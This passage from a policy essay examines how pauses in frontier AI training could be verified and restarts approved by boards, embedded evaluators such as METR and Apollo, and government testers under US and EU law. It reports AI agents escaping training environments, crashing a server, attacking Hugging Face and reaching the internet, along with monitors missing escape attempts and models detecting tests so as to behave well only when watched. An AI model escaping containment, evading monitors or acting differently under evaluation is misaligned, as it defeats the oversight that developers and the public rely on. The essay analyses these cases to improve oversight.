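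This protects a pause from impatient investors, who can't vote out the Trust's directors. It offers less protection from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. Each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the ordinary shares before the listing, so each has a large financial interest in how quickly Anthropic advances. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces that interest but does not remove it.

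Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider the financial cost of waiting, because they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the people the company affects and its public mission. An Anthropic director could lawfully argue that another month's delay would cost stockholders too much, but an OpenAI director who made that argument about a safety decision would break the company's commitment to the attorneys general.

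### The restarts of 2026

No published account records either body approving a restart in 2026. OpenAI named no person or committee that agreed to the August restart of its largest run in its reported explanation, or to the October restart in its statement as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The committee may have approved both restarts in private, as the 2025 memorandum seems to require, but the public can't tell.

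OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its investigation afterwards. If the 7 July restart had required the committee's approval, the committee could first have asked why the server crashed.

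Anthropic has not said who approved any return to the work it paused in August. Its pretraining delay runs until January 2027, so the Trust could still take part in the decision to resume pretraining, but nothing Anthropic has published requires the trustees' agreement.

### What such a body needs

Requiring a board's approval before a restart only helps if the board can recognise a bad restart. Suppose managers propose 100 restarts, 30 of them mistakes, and a board with its own evidence catches half of the mistakes. Then 15 bad restarts go ahead. If the board sees only evidence that the managers selected, close to 30 go ahead, because the evidence that convinced the managers will usually convince the board too.

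The table adds a board that has its own evidence on a third of the mistakes and catches half of those. It assumes that no board blocks a sound restart.

| Board's evidence | Bad restarts stopped | Bad restarts that go ahead | Share of approved restarts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, on every proposal | 15 | 15 | 82% |
| Its own, on a third of the mistakes | 5 | 25 | 74% |
| Only the managers' | 0 | 30 | 70% |

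The last column shows how much an outsider learns from the board's approval. Without a board, 70% of restarts would be sound. If the board relies on the managers, 70% of the restarts it approves would still be sound, so its approval gives a sceptic no new reason for confidence.

Kolter has the right to attend all of the company's board meetings and to receive the safety information its directors receive. That helps, but managers prepare that information for the directors. The committee would learn more from direct access to incident logs and monitoring alerts, from staff who can report to it privately, and from outside assessors who answer to it.

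A committee also needs people to read that evidence. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI must by contract give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could use that provision to demand its own engineers. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety".

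Members must also be able to refuse a restart without losing their seats. Anthropic's trustees serve only one-year terms, but they choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace them. But when Anthropic created the Trust, it allowed sufficiently large majorities of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule survived the listing, the security of those powers would depend heavily on whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards those majorities.

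The committee's refusal to approve a restart would have more force if the committee could publish it, because managers who went ahead anyway would have to answer for it in public. The 2025 undertakings do not give the committee a right to publish its decisions. OpenAI's company must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, which could describe those decisions, but it would come too late to affect a two-week pause.

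Nobody judging a restart should profit from it. Anthropic's trustees meet that test, but its directors do not have to. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares through stock units, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, according to a second Financial Express report on the listing. At OpenAI, the two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are notable customers. A customer gains less than a shareholder from an early restart, but may still want the next model soon.

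### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The power they used was much stronger than a veto over one training run. The board controlled the nonprofit, the nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had no vote.

The directors had to give way within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

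The directors had given no detailed reasons, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their financial interests. Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On her account, the board could dismiss the chief executive but had not secured a right to be told about a major release. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

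Despite this episode, a board might win a dispute over a restart. Refusing approval leaves the chief executive in place and may delay work by only a few weeks, so employees would have less reason to revolt. Andrew Freedman predicted that OpenAI would lose researchers if it did not pause, so some employees might even side with the board. A long refusal would be harder to sustain, because investors could withhold money and rivals could hire impatient staff.

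Anthropic's Trust is more exposed to this kind of conflict because its main formal power is to replace directors. To stop a restart, trustees would have to start a public fight over control of the company. If restarts required their approval, they could block one by refusing to sign.

### Whether insiders can reassure a sceptic

Internal bodies have some advantages over outside ones. Directors already have a legal relationship with the company, so managers can brief them within hours of an incident. Directors can also see information that would be dangerous to publish. For example, OpenAI's committee could have examined the flaw in the compression tool before the tool's maintainers released a fix. Members of internal bodies, such as Christiano, can question technical evidence that a court or a newspaper would struggle to follow. A company can also give its board the right to approve a restart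 without waiting for a new law.

Even so, a sceptic has little reason to accept an insider's unexplained approval. The October announcement would have looked the same to the public whether the committee had examined every test, agreed after a ten-minute call, or never been asked. Members can also come to share the company's outlook even if they have no financial interest in it. A member who believes that a less careful rival is about to take the lead may sincerely conclude that a risky restart is safer than staying paused.

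A company could answer part of this objection by having the board publish a short decision on the day of each restart. The decision could state which condition the board applied, what evidence it examined, who supplied it, and how many members disagreed. If OpenAI's committee had published one on 1 October, the public would have learned of the restart 22 days earlier.

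## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A board that must approve a restart still needs evidence selected by someone other than managers. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence and could also report to the public.

Suppose a developer halts reinforcement learning on its best model and promises not to resume until its monitors catch every attempt to escape from the training environment. An evaluator with an employee's access could check each day which jobs were running and confirm that training had stopped. Once the company believed it had fixed the problem, the evaluator could choose escape attempts to test the monitors and count how many they missed. If they missed four and the company declared the condition met anyway, the evaluator could publish the number and its disagreement.

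### Observing, publishing and blocking

A company can let an evaluator observe its work without allowing it to publish what it finds. That evaluator might discover a secret restart and be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Its presence may still make staff more careful, and it can warn managers about a mistake. But unless it can report a breach without the company's permission, it does little to raise the probability of public detection (q in the earlier calculation).

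If the evaluator can publish its findings, an unjustified restart becomes more damaging to the company, but only the power to block the restart would prevent it. No evaluator is known to have held that power in 2026, and there are reasons to withhold it. The evaluators are small private organisations with no public mandate, and a mistaken refusal could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A board, or a regulator acting under a law, could hold the power to block and rely on the evaluator's findings.

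### METR's review at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The review tested how much a frontier developer will show an outsider, though it did not concern a pause.

thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speedup met METR frequently. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

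METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A narrower measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the access taught them something they couldn't have learned from outside.

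Some of what METR saw would also help verify a pause. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs were completed in July, August–September and September–October. When Anthropic disclosed its August pause, it did not make clear what training continued. The pause covered only certain reinforcement learning environments and outside tests, so METR's dates do not contradict it, but they show that Anthropic completed other training at around the same time.

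### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes its full statement on the redactions. METR warns there that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

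Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, many of which matched his.

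That defence is reasonable for a report about research methods, which rivals could copy, but it would be much weaker for a report about a pause. If an evaluator wrote that no reinforcement learning had run on a certain model between 1 and 20 March, a rival would learn something about the company's schedule but nothing about how to train a better model. Anthropic had already let METR publish the months in which it completed three secret models, identified by codenames.

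METR also used its access to publicly disagree with Anthropic. It compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

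These criticisms show that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a developer that gave it access. But they came more than two months after the risk report they addressed. Although an objection that late can still correct the record, it cannot affect a restart after a two-week pause.

### The summer review at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They reported publicly on 22 October that they had found weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and resumed training on 1 October after the September pause. OpenAI could have used the findings in both decisions, but outsiders judging the restarts didn't know about them.

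If the two-week halt in reinforcement learning began in July, as Condon reported, the researchers were at OpenAI for at least part of it. They could have been the first outsiders to confirm an AI pause while it was happening. But their job was to test OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, so their report is not evidence that training stopped or that the later restarts were safe.

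OpenAI's terms were stricter than Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The two outside organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

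### Why hidden redactions matter

In the earlier example, a board with its own evidence caught half of the 30 mistakes among 100 proposed restarts, so 82% of the restarts it approved were sound. Suppose an evaluator does equally well, issuing 15 warnings and 85 favourable reports. If the company can secretly remove the warnings, all 100 reports look favourable and the public learns nothing from them.

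Suppose the evaluator can disclose that the company removed something important. The company redacts all 15 warnings and, for honest commercial reasons, a fifth of the favourable reports. The public sees 68 complete reports and 32 with important redactions. If the honest redactions are equally likely for sound and unsound restarts, 82% of the restarts with complete reports are still sound, compared with 44% of those with redacted reports. Readers therefore learn almost as much as if the warnings had appeared in full.

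METR has been able to make a clear statement of this kind before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In March, METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and described the public version's redactions in its review.

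### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he described as "employee-like access". This would have gone well beyond OpenAI's practice, since GPT-4, of supporting independent tests of early versions of its models before release. A researcher who tests a model can learn little about whether the company is keeping to a pause.

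On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

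The table summarises the terms that thezvi quotes or describes.

| Assessor | Length | Main question | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using conversations with staff |
| METR | Unconfirmed | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | One run only; terms of a second assessment, on monitoring, not settled |
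| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Unconfirmed | What does a model's internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Several of these questions bear on whether a restart is justified. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that models do not attempt subversion even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing its largest run, and Apollo's work could provide some. OpenAI also says the assessments complement its safety cases, which someone outside the company needs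 to challenge.

But no restart is known to depend on the answers. The run that METR will examine may be the one OpenAI restarted on 28 August. If so, METR will be looking for misbehaviour too late to inform the decision to restart.

Apollo's publication terms are the clearest. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a clear improvement on the summer review.

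Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets it publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which is called an attestation, or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An engineer might tell an Apollo researcher at lunch that a paused run restarted on Tuesday. The confirmation rule is sensible, because the engineer might have confused two runs. Apollo could look for the run in OpenAI's records, but the agreement may not give it access to the relevant ones. If OpenAI then refused to confirm the restart, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something, and possibly not until the report came out months later.

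The engineer might never get to speak, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

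OpenAI had fired all three shortly before, so they may have reason to judge the company harshly. But others with no such history made similar objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages on Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four organisations could really talk to staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team, and that it may withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

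thezvi makes the objection that matters most for a pause, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI paused training tomorrow, nothing in the published terms would require an assessor to confirm it.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

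Starting with short pilots is a reasonable way to develop a new practice, and these pilots may well produce useful findings. But OpenAI's reply does not reconcile the terms with Altman's promise. Employees can normally speak to colleagues without the company's approval, and they normally keep their access to the office's messages.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's pledge came first, in Amodei's September essay. In October, the company announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, including hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes these terms.

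The deal is separate from METR's review of Anthropic's research speed. McCandlish said the review began well before the pledge and was not part of it, though he thought it showed why evaluators are useful. The review therefore cannot prove that Anthropic has kept its pledge.

On the reported terms, Anthropic's deal is broader than any of OpenAI's four agreements because Anthropic's employees may share information by default. At OpenAI, Apollo needs the company's approval to speak to particular employees. However, the exception for architectures may matter for a restart. Anthropic says it is using its pretraining delay partly to check whether major advances in its algorithms are safe, and an evaluator may find that hard to judge without knowing the new model's design.

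No one has confirmed the number of evaluators, what they may publish, or whether they will check the delay. The delay would be a good first test of the arrangement. METR could confirm on a stated date that pretraining had not begun, and say before January whether it thinks Anthropic has met its own standards.

### Who the evaluator depends on

A developer can end an evaluator's access, so the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for risk assessments. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, which let it run their models without paying. METR uses the access and tokens for its evaluations and its wider research.

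METR has some protection because it does not depend on any one developer. It has worked with most of the leading ones, and it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Its conduct is also some evidence of independence. After its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version, and promised a further review if other changes materially affected its opinions. Anthropic still gave METR wider access later that year.

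If every company uses the same few evaluators, METR could repeat a mistake about how to detect misbehaviour at several of them. In such a small field, evaluators may also have personal ties to the people who review their findings. METR was once part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and his committee at OpenAI might have to weigh METR's findings. This doesn't show that either would be lenient with the other, but they should disclose the connection in any sign-off.

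Goodfire is harder to treat as independent of OpenAI. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI might make another offer. OpenAI is also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and the work is meant to help it train models. Goodfire can help OpenAI find problems, but it may not be a suitable judge of whether OpenAI should be allowed to restart.

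Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says it fired the three employees for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, and that it supports their call for outside auditing. All three dispute the company's reasons.

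The public evidence does not show who is right, but the three warned in a letter that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Even if OpenAI acted fairly, an engineer who notices a quiet restart may now hesitate to tell an evaluator.

Developers have secrets to protect, and an evaluator can leak them by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Restricted devices and some limits on topics are reasonable precautions, and a company can take them without choosing which employees an evaluator may interview.

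### What an evaluator can and cannot establish

An evaluator with good access can be fairly certain that a particular training run has stopped. They will find it much harder to judge whether it is safe to start again, because that depends on how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

Outside evaluation is harder when models recognise a test and behave well only during it. On 16 November, METR's *Notes* described an experiment by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

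Outside evaluators can also have too much evidence to read. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents because they couldn't read all the material themselves. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident.

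More time helps evaluators but doesn't remove their uncertainty. During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR several times changed its view of what might slow the company's research as it received more detail, and it was still not confident in its final view. An evaluator in that position may have to report that it can't tell whether a restart condition has been met, and the terms of the condition should make that answer a reason to stay paused.

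### Minimum terms for a useful statement

An evaluator's statement could support a restart if its agreement with the developer included at least these terms:

- The evaluator is already working inside the company when the pause begins. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days by its own count, too short a time to negotiate access and learn how the systems work.
- It can see every job on every cluster where the paused work could run, and it chooses which records to examine and which tests to carry out.
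- It can speak privately to any employee involved, and the company promises not to punish anyone for answering.
- It judges the restart condition that the company published, in the wording that applied when testing began.
- It publishes its conclusion before the restart, whether it agrees, disagrees or cannot tell.
- The company can redact technical details but not the conclusion or the dates of the halt. The evaluator can disclose every important redaction, and a board committee or government tester sees the full version.
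- If a finding needs the company's attestation, the company has two days to respond. The evaluator can publish a refusal and what it concerned.
- The company cannot end the evaluator's access before the statement appears, and both sides disclose any payments, free use of models or offers to buy the evaluator.

A restart condition might require monitors to stop all 300 escape attempts within 15 minutes. A statement under these terms might then read: "We checked all five clusters daily and found no training on Model A between 1 and 20 March. The monitors stopped 298 of 300 escape attempts within 15 minutes. The condition required all 300, so the company has not met it. The company redacted the explanation of how the other two attempts worked, but the redaction does not affect our conclusion."

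The company could still restart immediately, but it would be acting contrary to a published finding. The evaluator's agreement would be binding only if the company gave up that option, for example by having its board refuse any restart until the evaluator confirmed that the condition was met.

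## Sign-off by government testers

An embedded evaluator can tell the public that a restart is unjustified but can't block the restart. A government could block it if a law gave it that power.

Suppose a developer has repaired its training environment after an escape and wants to restart. A government tester attacks the environment for a week and gets out twice. If the tester's role is only to advise, the developer can restart anyway. If the developer has publicly promised to wait for the tester's approval, it can still restart, but it would break that promise. If a statute forbids restarting without approval, restarting would be illegal, and a court could order the developer to stop.

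### What the American and British testers may do

CAISI, the American tester, is part of the Commerce Department. Congress had never formally authorised it when a June 2026 House draft proposed to do so and to allow it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Without a statute, its duties can change with the administration. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name in June 2025.

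CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. mehdielamine's *On Oversight* describes agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed to let the government test their models before release. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

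The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, and no British statute lets it block a model. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it wrote that the institute was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any system as safe. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

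No published account describes a developer asking either body to approve a restart in 2026, and neither is known to have offered. The British institute's founding position would make a general approval awkward, but a developer could ask a tester to report only whether the company's monitors had caught every escape, as in the earlier 300-attempt test, without calling the model safe. The developer would have to promise in advance to stay paused unless the tester answered yes.

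### The export-control halt in June

The US government has already used export-control restrictions to interrupt access to AI models. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

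This is the closest known case of an American AI company needing the government's permission to resume something. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so lifting them does not mean that a tester has found a model safe. The June restrictions also stopped access to finished models, not a training run.

### Which rules reach training

The European Union has the strongest AI law in force. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission can demand documents, ask for a model's source code and appoint experts to test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require new safeguards, restrict the model's availability in Europe, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover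 of $70 billion could be fined up to $2.1 billion, slightly more than the penalty calculated earlier as enough to deter a quiet restart.

Most of these powers apply once a model is on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, so the Commission may hear about a large run before it ends. But the Act gives the Commission no clear power to forbid the run, and it may not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

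The Act also lets the Commission turn some voluntary promises into legal commitments, if a developer offers them as safeguards during talks with the Commission about a serious risk. For example, a developer with a model on the European market could offer to keep one of the model's functions switched off until it passed a stated test. No developer is known to have done this as part of a pause.

American states mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all focus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. California's law also requires developers to report on internal use. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An audit or a report under these laws might reveal a premature restart, but none of the three is known to let a state agency forbid one.

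Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding". Internal controls can cover training as well as release, so the accord may cover more of a company's work than the state laws do, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

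| Rule or arrangement | Legally binding | Training and internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI or the UK institute | No | Only if the developer allows it | Testing before release, with no power to block |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notice of very large models; no clear power to halt training | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US export controls | Yes | Not known to have stopped a training run | Interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June |
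| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | Disclosure, including of some internal risks | Disclosure; no known power to block |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and outside audit | The same |

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has proposed both a weak and a strong version of a government power to halt AI. In June 2026 it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compared this with the inspections that aircraft must pass before they fly.

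In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a small number of congressional offices. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, says the halt would last 45 days.

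Amodei's principles of 30 November went much further. They would let an agency block training as well as release, subject to a defined administrative process, and Amodei suggested that CAISI set the thresholds. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, summarises the principles in detail.

| | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency |
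| Grounds for a halt | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Sources of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | These and other national-security risks |
| What it could stop | A model's release or use | Release, internal deployment and training |
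| Other federal agencies | Barred from suspending development, deployment or internal use | No comparable ban reported |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Free to go further than federal law in most areas |

The difference would have mattered after an OpenAI agent reached the live internet in September. Commerce could hardly have persuaded a judge that resuming training on 1 October created an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, so the draft bill would probably not have delayed the restart. Under the November principles, an agency could have asked whether OpenAI's security was adequate for such a capable model and blocked training until it was.

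The two plans also put the burden of proof on different sides. Under the draft bill, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. Under the other plan, which sets a threshold that a developer may pass only with adequate safeguards, the developer has to show that it has them, as in a safety case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also puts the burden on the developer at its checkpoints. It proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models in a single national project.

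Requiring a judge to decide on a halt has some merit, since federal judges serve for life and an administration can't dismiss one for refusing. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The ban on action by other agencies supports this reading.

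Anthropic defended the draft as a starting point. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to see passed, partly because the ideas in Amodei's first pacing essay were so new. He said the draft was meant to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That is a looser test than the one in the reported text, which requires an imminent catastrophe. He also promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could, for example, regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

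thezvi replied that circulating a bill means circulating what you are asking for. The November principles fit better with Cimino's account of what the company wants, but they are an outline in an essay, while the October draft was legislative text that a member of Congress could have introduced.

### OpenAI, the White House and Congress

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework for federal regulation that appears to be OpenAI's. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, developers could release the model anyway, so a tester too overworked to finish would in effect approve it. The review concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Tech Trenches points out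 that OpenAI's later proposal for capability limits named no enforcer.

The Trump administration has asked for access, signed voluntary agreements and used export controls, but has not backed a general power to forbid training or restarts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that congressional Republicans have followed his lead. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the White House could resist any bill they pass.

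Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

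*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was waiting for a committee hearing in September. It would also bring the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Another House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

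### How regulators cleared the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have grounded a plane and then set the terms for its return to service. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Chinese and European regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March 2019.

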